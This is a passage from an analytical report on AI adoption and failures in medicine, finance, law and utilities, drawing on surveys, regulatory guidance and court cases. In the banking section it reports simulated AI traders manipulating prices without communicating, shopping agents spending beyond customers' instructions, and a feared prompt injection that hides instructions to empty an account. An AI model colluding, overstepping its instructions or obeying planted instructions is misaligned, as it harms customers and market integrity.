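Pouyan Golshani, a radiologist, and Mary Joseph analysed the 1,430 entries with authorisation dates up to the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 76.5% of them, according to *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from Golshani's company, GigHz. The FDA authorised fewer than two AI medical devices a year on average between 1995 and 2014, and 331 in 2025. Golshani thinks radiology leads because it already had digital images, common file formats and systems for sending scans to the person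 who reads them, so developers had somewhere to put their software. This is plausible, but he and Joseph didn't test it. If he is right, safety is only one of the reasons AI spreads at different speeds across medicine.

The FDA's list is a poor measure of AI in medicine, though people often cite it as one. Golshani and Joseph counted authorisations, which measure deployment in the sense used here. One device on the list may read a million scans a year while another has no customers. The FDA also warns that the list isn't comprehensive. Its staff find devices mainly by searching the public summaries of authorisation documents for AI-related terms, so they could miss a device whose maker described it differently.

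FDA authorisation doesn't always mean that a company has shown in a trial that patients do better. The FDA lists devices that came to market by any of three routes, and most came through 510(k), which Mesko describes as a streamlined process for devices similar to existing ones. Authorisation is a real check on the product, and more than note-taking software gets, but a hospital's scanners and patients may differ from those the manufacturer used.

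The hospital survey is a better measure of the amount of use. In 2025, 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images. This use is common, but less widespread than risk prediction. Image reading has an outside regulator, while risk prediction often does not. Nobody has published how many scans AI helps interpret.

### Risk prediction and Epic's sepsis tool

Hospitals were making high-stakes use of AI well before they had chatbots. Chang and colleagues found that 66% of US hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2023, and 71% did in 2024. Of the hospitals that used it in 2023, 92%, or roughly six in ten of all US hospitals, used it to predict how inpatients' health would develop, for example to catch a disease early. The share of hospitals with predictive AI was 70% in 2025, but the questions had changed, so the three years are not strictly comparable.

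Much of this technology is old. Chang and colleagues count traditional statistical models as predictive AI and say health care has used them for decades. Like the survey of predictive tools, this suggests that new techniques arrive slowly. It doesn't suggest that consequential uses are rare, since the most common use is predicting which inpatients will deteriorate.

Chang and colleagues suggest that treatment recommendations are less common because the risk of error is higher. A simpler factor may be whether a hospital gets predictive AI from its EHR vendor. Among hospitals that did, 53% used predictive AI to recommend treatments, compared with 16% of those that got it only from elsewhere. The two groups probably differ in other ways too, but a tool built into software the staff already use is much easier to adopt than one that needs its own contract and connection to patient records.

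Epic, whose EHR runs in about half of US hospitals, is the company best placed to supply tools this way. In 2024, 90% of hospitals using Epic's EHR, the market leader, had predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Epic's sepsis tool is the best-known failure in the field. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain what went wrong.

Epic trained the model on past patients' records to predict who would develop sepsis. One of the variables it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the variable was partly a record of the doctor's own diagnosis. Suppose 100 patients in the test data had sepsis, and doctors had already started antibiotics for 60 of them. A model that only flagged patients on antibiotics would seem to catch 60 cases. It would be useless on a real ward, because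 doctors would already be treating those 60 patients and the model would miss the 40 who needed an alert.

The numbers in this example are invented, and Epic's model used other variables too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the error as using a feature from the future. This error explains why the tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed most sepsis cases in hospitals, where it also overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The false alerts matter as much as the misses, because a doctor who has dismissed many of them may well dismiss a correct one.

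Narayanan and Kapoor use the tool as a cautionary example, but staff at hospitals were already getting its alerts before outside researchers published a validation in 2021. Each of those hospitals had the patient records it needed to check the tool. The case is evidence that errors like this are hard to catch, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, and that hospitals will install a high-stakes tool largely on the supplier's word.

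Hospitals seem to be checking their AI models more. Among those using predictive AI in 2024, 71% had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% had done so for bias, up from 44%. Only 58% monitored most or all of their models after installing them, and at 18% the respondent didn't know whether anyone did. The respondent was meant to be the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, so it seems likely that nobody was monitoring the models at many of these hospitals.

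Hospitals often spread responsibility for predictive AI across several groups. Two thirds had a committee or task force for it, 60% held department leaders accountable, and 74% named more than one responsible group. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, which use several layers of checks on their models. It could also mean that each group assumes another has checked the tools. Small and independent hospitals were less likely to do their own evaluations. They were also less likely to have predictive AI, which was present in 37% of independent hospitals and 86% of those in a larger system.

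### Advice on diagnosis

The share of doctors using AI for what the AMA calls "assistive diagnosis" barely rose between 2023 and 2024, then went from 12% to 17% by early 2026.

That is faster growth, but 17% is still a small minority more than three years after ChatGPT's release, so on this measure Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up so far. It may not hold for much longer. Of the doctors who considered assistive diagnosis relevant to their practice, 45% told the AMA that they already used it or expected to by the end of 2026. People tend to be optimistic about their plans, so the next survey will be a better test.

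Another result from the same survey fits the slow-diffusion view much less well. The share of doctors using AI to summarise medical research and standards of care rose from 13% in 2024 to 39% in 2026, and this is now the most common use. Some of this is surely background research, but a doctor who asks for the standard of care for a pregnant patient with a blood clot is asking how to treat her. If the summary gives the wrong drug, it could do as much harm as a wrong diagnosis. Whether doctors rarely use AI for diagnostic and treatment advice therefore depends a lot on which of these requests are counted, and the AMA's categories don't separate them.

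Doctors' answers about regulation support one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Doctors ranked clear rules on liability first among seven measures that might increase their trust in AI tools and their use of them, and 88% said that validation of safety and effectiveness by a trusted body was important for adopting a tool. Yet the share of doctors using AI rose from 48% to 72% while they were still asking for those rules, so worry about liability evidently didn't prevent the increase.

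Regulators haven't settled how to treat this kind of advice. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper seeking feedback on how it should assess and monitor medical devices built on generative AI. The paper sets no requirements, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It proposes adjusting scrutiny to a device's clinical significance and autonomy, which are close to the severity and advise-or-act distinctions this report uses. It also notes that a manufacturer may build on another company's model, so somebody has to monitor both the device and the model. By August 2026, more than three quarters of hospitals were using generative AI for at least one purpose.

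Surveys can't show whether the advice makes care better or worse. Researchers have to test it with real patients, as Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, did with language-model advice. Such a trial can compare errors in visits with and without the advice. The total number of visits is also known, so researchers can calculate an error rate, which they can't do from a survey of doctors because it doesn't provide that total. Trials measure common errors much better than rare disasters. Results may also differ between settings, since a tool that helps in a clinic with few specialists could do less good, or more harm, in a teaching hospital with many.

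### Tools the hospital hasn't approved

Nearly all of these figures still leave out nurses who use chatbots on their own phones. The AMA came closest to covering this kind of use when it asked doctors about patient privacy. It found that 71% were somewhat or very concerned about privacy when using AI tools that their institution hadn't provided, compared with 42% for tools it had. These answers don't show how many doctors use tools their institution hasn't provided, because a worried doctor might avoid such tools or use them daily.

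Unapproved use may be common. Thirty-five percent of doctors use AI every day in their personal lives, so they already have it available when a hard case comes up. Scott Alexander's account of his own practice fits this, though he is only one doctor. But hospitals have been supplying more tools of their own, and a doctor with a good approved tool has less reason to use AI on her phone.

Approval matters because it determines who can notice a failure. If a hospital's own tool gives bad advice, the hospital can in principle find the record and look for other patients it affected. But if a doctor consults a chatbot on her private account and prescribes the wrong dose, the hospital's records may show only her prescription. The AMA relies on doctors' own reports and doesn't check whether their employers provided the tools, so its 72% would include this doctor without distinguishing her from a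 colleague using an approved tool.

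## Banks, insurers and markets

Large banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they use, so regulators can ask about each one. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat their customers, have asked in a series of surveys how important each use of AI is and how much the system decides by itself. Surveys of other sectors mostly leave out both questions.

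In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of the 118 responding firms used AI, including 95% of the insurers. The firms rated 62% of their uses as low in "materiality", 22% as medium and 16% as high. Of all uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. About a quarter of the 55% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions but was supposed to leave critical or ambiguous ones to a person.

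Materiality mainly measures how important a system is to the firm. The rating can reflect the sums involved, the number of customers affected, and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. A lending model that scores every applicant would probably get a high rating, while a chatbot that talks to a few hundred customers in arrears might not, even though a wrong answer could lead to one of them losing their home.

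The survey also counts uses rather than decisions. Suppose a bank has 100 AI systems, of which 98 each contribute to 1,000 decisions a day and two are fully autonomous fraud filters that each check a million payments a day. Those two systems would make about 95% of the decisions. The real proportions are unknown, but 2% of uses could easily account for a large share of AI decisions in British finance.

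The 75% figure also does not describe the whole sector. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites another official survey, from early 2025, in which 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI. That survey's category includes property firms, while 50 of the 118 firms in the Bank of England's survey were UK banks. The Census Bureau's figure for American finance and insurance firms is between the two, at about a third.

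### The 2026 survey

The Bank of England and the FCA published a new edition of their survey on 26 October 2026. The table draws on two summaries, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196, of which 105 answered the full survey |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
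| Newer kinds of model | Foundation models: 17% of uses | Generative AI: 56% of systems |
| Supplied by third parties | 33% of uses | 39% of systems |
| Most autonomous | 2% of uses are fully autonomous | 2% of firms have agents with broad autonomy |

Legal 500 cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. The two figures of 2% measure different things, so they don't show that nothing has changed. If the 2026 figure refers to the 105 firms that answered in full, it represents about two firms.

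In the full survey, 80% of firms had deployed agents, mainly to recommend actions to staff, who then decide. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments. These findings are good evidence for the slow-diffusion view because they concern a new technology and the specific decisions in which mistakes are expensive.

The most important systems are concentrated in a few firms. The top ten respondents had 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of the high-materiality ones, according to Lewis Silkin. High-stakes use could therefore grow a lot while the share of firms using AI stayed the same.

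Outside suppliers provided 53% of the high-materiality systems in 2026, up from about a third in 2024. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reports that only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. Hospitals took a similar risk when they installed Epic's sepsis tool. In finance, one faulty update from a shared supplier could cause errors at many banks on the same day.

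### Fraud filters and drafting tools

"AI adoption" in finance covers two technologies with very different histories. The older one is machine learning that produces a score or a forecast. Fraud models score card payments, and banks can block payments that score too high. Credit models score loan applicants, and trading firms use forecasts to choose what to buy and sell. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, was already telling its examiners how to assess credit-scoring models in 1997.

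Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, are the newer technology. Banks mostly use them to search documents, write code and help with customer service. In 2024, foundation models had their largest shares of AI use in firms' legal and human resources departments. The most common type of model overall was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

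Automation was well established in consequential areas of British finance in 2024, but little of it used foundation models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Firms rated 12% of their foundation-model uses as high in materiality. These made up about 2% of all AI uses, while high-materiality uses of every kind made up 16%, so other methods accounted for roughly seven in eight high-materiality uses.

By 2026 the newer technology made up more than half of the reported systems, but it may have been added alongside the old models without replacing them. A firm with 83 older systems and 17 foundation models in 2024 could have kept all 83 and still reached 56% by adding 89 generative ones. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that firms reported using generative AI and agents more widely than older machine learning, and that four of the five most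 common uses were in the back office. More than half of the firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI, yet reported high maturity in generative AI and agents, so they may be using a loose definition of maturity.

Banks have decades of experience with high-stakes automation in credit scoring and fraud detection. That experience does not extend to language models that could give a customer ruinous advice, or to savers who ask a chatbot at home.

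### How a bank checks a credit model

American regulators issued guidance on model risk in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The current version is in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The developers first state what the model is for. They then choose data on past loans, build the model, and test it on loans they held back and on loans from a different period. A model that works only for the years used to build it would fail the second test.

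People independent of the developers then validate the model. Under the guidance, they need the expertise to criticise it and enough standing in the bank to force changes. They examine its design and compare its predictions with what borrowers did. Suppose one input is whether the bank's collections team ever phoned the borrower. This would predict default very well in old records, but it doesn't exist for a new applicant. A validator could catch this flaw by asking which inputs the bank will have when someone applies. Epic's sepsis tool had the same kind of flaw.

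Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. A bank that urgently needs the model can use it before validation, with tighter limits or closer monitoring. The guidance doesn't specify who must give approval. Once the model is in use, staff monitor whether defaults still match its predictions, and they may have to adjust or rebuild it if the economy or the bank's customers change. Models that matter more to the bank get more thorough checks.

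These checks can show a bank which of its borrowers defaulted, but not which of the people it refused would have repaid. If it wrongly turns down 300 good applicants, none of those errors will appear in its loan records. Banks therefore learn much less from wrongful refusals, which hurt applicants, than from loans that lose money.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. To find the reasons behind a complex model's score, lenders can use Shapley values, a method that tests each input in combination with the others. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 64% of the firms using AI used this method to explain their models.

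Suppose the average applicant scores 50. The model would give one woman a score of 45 based on her income alone, 30 based on her missed payments alone, and 20 based on both. Adding the missed payments lowers her score by 20 points if they come first and by 25 if they come after income, an average of 22.5. The same calculation gives 7.5 points for income. The two averages add up to the full 30-point drop, and missed payments are the main reason for it.

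An applicant who learns that missed payments weighed heavily in a model's decision can check whether she really missed them. She can't tell from the explanation whether they deserved so much weight. A language model could write a more fluent explanation, but that explanation might not describe what produced the decision.

### Guidance that leaves out language models

The 2026 guidance covers traditional models and older machine learning, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that used a language model to assess the same car loans would have to decide for itself which controls are suitable. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left out generative and agentic AI because these systems change too quickly for a fixed framework, not because they need no governance.

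The guidance for older models is mainly aimed at banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas the 2011 version had no such threshold, according to Management Solutions (2026). The current guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. It creates no new requirements for banks, as the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes. The framework's four illustrative tiers run from tools under full human control, with no access to sensitive data, to partly or fully autonomous systems that could have a large effect on customers or the bank. The tiers therefore take account of customers' losses, which the British survey's materiality ratings can miss. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory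 Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) cites the OCC's example that a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, describes American regulators asking banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they would shut those agents down. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

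Narayanan and Kapoor count partly on regulation to keep adoption slow. American regulators have so far regulated language models in banks only loosely, but banks have been cautious anyway. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. This presumably refers to the newer kind of AI, because automated trading is decades old. The caution may not last, since the OCC said in the spring that banks may consider using generative AI and agents more for "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

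### The Flash Crash of 2010

Automated trading became important before regulators had suitable rules for it. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell to about 9% below its previous close, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Shares in some well-known companies briefly traded for a cent.

Staff at the two US market regulators concluded that a fund's selling program had helped set off the crash. The program was selling about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value followed the stock market. It aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders' computers bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster into a falling market. Others have disputed how much the program mattered, and prosecutors later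 charged a London trader over fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

An automatic five-second pause in futures trading halted the fall in futures prices. The stock market had its own circuit breakers, but the overall fall was too small to trigger them. About five weeks later, regulators approved automatic pauses for individual shares.

The selling program was far simpler than a chatbot, so the OCC is right to consider what a system can do as well as how advanced it is. People also learned safety lessons from the crash unusually quickly, because everyone could see it and the exchanges had a record of every trade. Newer systems could fail in less familiar ways. In a Wharton study that 凤凰网 describes, simulated AI traders came to manipulate prices without communicating, by repeatedly responding to one another.

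### Agents with a customer's password

Banks can decide how much control to give their own agents, but customers have started using agents of their own. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported in October that banks had detected personal agents operating in accounts. Meta's launch of an assistant called Muse apparently triggered the banks' response, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. If a customer gives an agent her password, the bank's systems can't distinguish it from her, and the agent can do whatever she can.

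AI systems that take actions do not always need an institution's permission. A bank customer, for example, can give an agent access to her savings in a minute.

The banks reacted within weeks. JPMorgan, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said in October that they don't allow outside agents to log in and act in customers' accounts, though some agents can still read balances through approved connections. Wells Fargo chose not to impose a general block. Under its terms from 24 November, every transaction an agent starts counts as authorised by the customer, who bears the risk.

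So far, few AI agents seem to be trying to move clients' money. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocks such agents 10 to 20 times a week. In Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*, he calls this "not many" and says he thinks people aren't using agents this way in their financial lives. But Schwab can count only the agents it catches, and it may not notice one that logs in as the customer.

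Companies are also testing, with official approval, agents that make payments. The FCA's testing programmes include several pilots of such payments, according to Legal 500. The United States hasn't settled who pays for an agent's mistake. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that a nominee for a senior Treasury post declined to answer that question at a Senate hearing in November. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, says agents shouldn't have access to accounts yet. It fears that a fraudster could hide instructions in something an agent reads and get the agent to empty the account.

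Mistakes by AI shopping agents may be harder to detect than theft. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. If the customer tells the agent to spend up to $200 on a coat and it spends $600, the bank's records may show only an ordinary purchase.

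## Law firms and courts

Law firms rarely publish their mistakes with AI, but judges often describe them in public decisions. No other profession has a comparable public record of such mistakes. Since 2025, a researcher has found more than 2,000 cases in which someone relied on material that an AI system had made up.

### Most lawyers now use AI

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national organisation of US lawyers, asked its members about AI before ChatGPT came out. In its technology survey, 10% of lawyers used AI tools in 2021, according to Above the Law's *Legal tech adoption* (2025). The ABA put the figure at 10.9% in 2023. LawNext's *ABA tech survey finds growing adoption of AI in legal practice* (2025) reports that it rose to 30% in 2024.

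Some of that jump may be due to lawyers knowing more about their own firms. In 2023, 59% of respondents didn't know the answer or said they didn't know enough about AI to give one, and this fell to 40% in 2024. Among lawyers who gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from about 26% to 50%, so it roughly doubled, while the share among all respondents nearly tripled. In 2023, nearly four in five lawyers at firms with 100 to 499 attorneys couldn't answer, the highest share for any firm size. LawNext also points out that the 2024 report never defines "artificial intelligence".

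Growth continued in a newer series, with AI use among Texas lawyers rising from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). AI took little more than two years to reach 30%, while cloud software took five, according to Above the Law. That is fast for a cautious profession, and it fits Scott Alexander's claim that professionals start using chatbots without waiting for their institutions.

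Law firms have adopted generative AI more slowly than the people who work in them. The software company 8am surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in autumn 2025, and 69% used general-purpose generative AI for work, up from 31% in the previous year's report. Only 46% said their firm had adopted such tools, and 34% said it had adopted AI made for lawyers (LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026)). The gap is odd because 45% of the respondents were solo practitioners, who are more or less their own firms. Some of them presumably think of their chatbot use as a personal habit rather than something their firm has adopted.

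Big firms buy AI, but a licence doesn't show how many lawyers use it. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 attorneys that gave details of their technology used legal AI tools in 2025. Firms could skip questions, so those with nothing to report may have skipped this one. Law360's *Law Firms Embrace AI, But Full Deployment Remains Rare* reports that 80% of the nearly 600 firms surveyed by the International Legal Technology Association in 2025 were using or exploring generative AI, mostly through pilots.

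How much of this use is high-stakes is harder to measure. In the 8am survey, 58% of those using general-purpose tools used them to draft correspondence, 58% for general research, and 43% to draft documents. Legal research was the most common use in Texas, at 53% of the lawyers who used AI. None of these categories shows whether the output was used in advice to a client or in a court filing. A lawyer might write a letter to confirm a meeting or to advise a client to reject a settlement. Research becomes advice when the lawyer repeats it to the client, and if the client is deciding whether to plead guilty, a wrong answer could put him in prison.

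### Four reasons for lawyers to be careful

The first reason is confidentiality. A lawyer who pastes a client's file into a public chatbot may breach her duty to keep it secret. She may also endanger privilege, the rule that generally keeps conversations between lawyers and clients out of court. In the 8am survey, 46% of respondents called data security a significant barrier to their firm's adoption, and 39% said the same of privilege.

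Lawyers also have a duty of competence, and they had a duty to read the cases they cite long before chatbots existed. The ABA issued a formal ethics opinion on generative AI in 2024. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the opinion requires managers at law firms to set clear policies on AI, and the amount of checking a lawyer must do under it depends on the tool and the task.

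Malpractice liability gives lawyers a financial reason to check a chatbot's work. A client who loses money through a lawyer's carelessness can sue, and the lawyer's insurer will often pay. The newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina reports that some major insurers are excluding liabilities arising from generative AI in new policies. If malpractice insurers add the same exclusion, a firm would have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, and its partners would probably care more about who checks the work.

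Some courts require lawyers to label anything they produced with AI. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal website Above the Law, expects such rules to become useless because AI is entering almost all the software that lawyers use, so every document would need the label (KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026)). Requiring accuracy therefore seems likely to remain useful for longer than requiring lawyers to disclose their tools. One US state has changed its court rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it.

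These duties may have slowed adoption, but they haven't stopped it. In Texas, 59% of the lawyers who chose not to use AI gave ethical concerns as a reason, yet use doubled in two years. The year after the ABA told managers to set policies, only 9% of respondents to the 8am survey said their firm had a written policy that it actively enforced. Another 43% said their firm had no formal policy and no plans for one, and 54% said the same of training.

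Narayanan and Kapoor expected liability and professional codes to prevent widespread irresponsible use, not use in general, so high adoption doesn't refute their prediction. The court cases are a better test, because filing a brief without checking that the cases it cites exist is irresponsible by any standard.

### Mata v. Avianca and the cases that followed

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a personal injury. When the airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim, his lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply. They later said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. The reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. After Avianca and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

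In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, he punished them both for the original error and for their conduct after the problem came to light.

Newspapers around the world covered the case. Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, but two years later he called that hope naive (Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*).

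Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started a database of such cases in 2025. He normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, and discussed it more than in passing. An accusation by the other side isn't enough. In a few of the cases he includes, nobody confirmed the use of AI. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated tools, and covers the United States best because its court records are easier to get.

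*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026, compared with 116 in May 2025.

When Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 US entries (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The number of entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the part of 2026 covered by the download. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction. Where an entry gives a sum of money, the median is $3,000, although a case in Oregon cost more than $110,000.

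In 2025, most of the lawyers whom courts punished or threatened to punish over AI errors came from small firms, according to Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* (2025). Small firms rely more on general-purpose chatbots and have fewer colleagues to check a draft. But there are many small firms, so their lawyers may not make these errors more often than other lawyers.

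### Are invented citations becoming rarer?

The database's worldwide quarterly count has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had found only 117 from the fourth quarter, compared with about 220 at the third quarter's pace. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding older cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November. At most 117 of these can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise. Courts also take time to rule on a filing, and judges may write less about invented citations as they get used to seeing them.

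Even so, if lawyers were using AI more during the same months, a fall of almost a fifth between the first and third quarters is encouraging and would reflect real safety learning. But if Charlotin is right about the cause, most of that learning happened at the companies that make the models. Lawyers may not have become any more careful, and a lawyer who has never caught her chatbot inventing a case may check it less.

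### What a test of legal research tools found

AI research tools made for lawyers are designed to prevent invented citations by searching a database of real cases first. The software gives the most relevant documents to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent a case, but the search can still return the wrong case and the model can still misread a real one.

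Researchers at Stanford, led by Varun Magesh, put about 200 legal questions to AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support what it said. By that standard, the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. The rate covers much more than invented cases, so it isn't the share of answers with a fake citation.

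The study appeared in a journal in 2025 but tested tools from 2024, so its percentages are out of date. The problem persists, though. In April 2026 a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted suppliers, in a case where a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. Charlotin compared suppliers' past and present marketing and found that most had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

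The database can't replace a newer test of the tools' reliability. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the database suggests specialist tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots. That may well be true, but in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the tool is unidentified or only implied. Where the tool is known, ChatGPT appears most often, as one would expect of the most widely used tool even if it were no worse than the rest.

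### Errors that a judge can look up

Courts are unusually good at finding invented citations because opponents have a strong motive to look for them and a judge can check in a minute whether a case exists. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana, Jerry Edwards Jr, found seven quotations in a lawyer's brief that were misrepresented or didn't appear in the cited decisions. A law clerk had caught other invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the brief without reviewing it. The judge fined him $1,000.

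Opposing lawyers are paid to find each other's mistakes, a protection that few doctors or financial advisers have. But it covers only a small part of what lawyers do.

| Mistake | Who might notice | Would it enter the database? |
|---|---|---|
| A brief cites an invented case | The opponent, the judge or a clerk | Yes, if the judge discusses it and Charlotin finds the decision |
| A brief misdescribes a real case | Someone who reads that case closely | Sometimes |
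| A contract omits a protection | The client, if a dispute ever depends on it | Almost never |
| A lawyer advises a client to settle for too little | Possibly nobody | Almost never |

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot how long her client has to sue, and it gives a deadline that has already passed, when he has a year left. She tells him he is too late. He never files a claim, so no opponent or judge sees the mistake, and he may never learn that he had a case. This could harm him far more than a fake citation would, since Charlotin says that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations in their briefs.

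Even in court filings, some errors go undetected. The company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors from the database and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations (Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026)). Misrepresentations take longer to spot because someone has to read and understand the case, so their true share is probably higher. If better tools replace invented cases with subtle misreadings of real ones, the database could record fewer errors while the actual number stays the same.

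An opponent without a lawyer may be unable to check a brief for AI errors. Two federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, have themselves issued rulings full of errors after failing to verify AI output, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*.

The database also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. The 361 entries would represent about one in 280 filings if American lawyers used AI in 100,000 filings in 2026, or about one in 28,000 if they used it in ten million. Both totals are hypothetical, and the surveys of lawyers don't show which is closer, since they count users and not filings.

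Charlotin himself has concluded that hallucinations are not a major problem and that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". This seems reasonable for invented citations in court, since a few thousand known cases worldwide is a small number when most American lawyers use AI, and the usual result is a warning or a modest fine. But we can infer almost nothing from these cases about contracts, settlements and private advice, where we would see no record of failures whether AI was doing the work well or badly.

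Researchers could measure part of this without relying on judges to notice errors. They could take a random sample of court filings from before and after ChatGPT's release, run every citation through an automated checker, such as the one Charlotin built, and have lawyers read a smaller sample closely. That would give an error rate per filing and show how many errors judges miss. Contracts and legal advice are confidential, so the best evidence on them would probably come from malpractice insurers, who at least see the mistakes that clients discover.

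## Power, water, transport and nuclear operators

There is little sign that AI runs power grids. If it were running them badly, we would probably notice some of the results, such as power cuts, though we might not know the cause. Bad legal advice, by contrast, can go unnoticed for years. The best-documented uses of AI in essential services are in electricity, and most of them make predictions or advise staff.

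Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic systems. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies issued guidance on using AI in these systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance uses a standard scheme, the Purdue model, to sort devices by how close they are to the physical equipment. Sensors and motors are at level 0, the controllers that run them are at level 1, and control-room and site-wide monitoring are at levels 2 and 3. Ordinary business computers are at levels 4 and 5.

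Operators typically use language models only on their business computers, and use older predictive machine learning in the systems closer to physical equipment. A water company could therefore give every office worker a chatbot without connecting any chatbot to a pump.

### What happens when each use goes wrong

| Use | Example | Worst plausible result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Inspectors at a US power cooperative use a private AI system | Injury, if someone follows a wrong instruction |
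| Forecasting and maintenance | The Texas grid operator predicts how much charge batteries hold | An outage, if there is too little reserve power |
| Advice to operators | California's grid operator uses agents to review planned equipment outages | An outage, if a reviewer approves a dangerous combination |
| Direct control | Software in Louisiana reportedly reroutes power automatically | An outage or injury before anyone can intervene |

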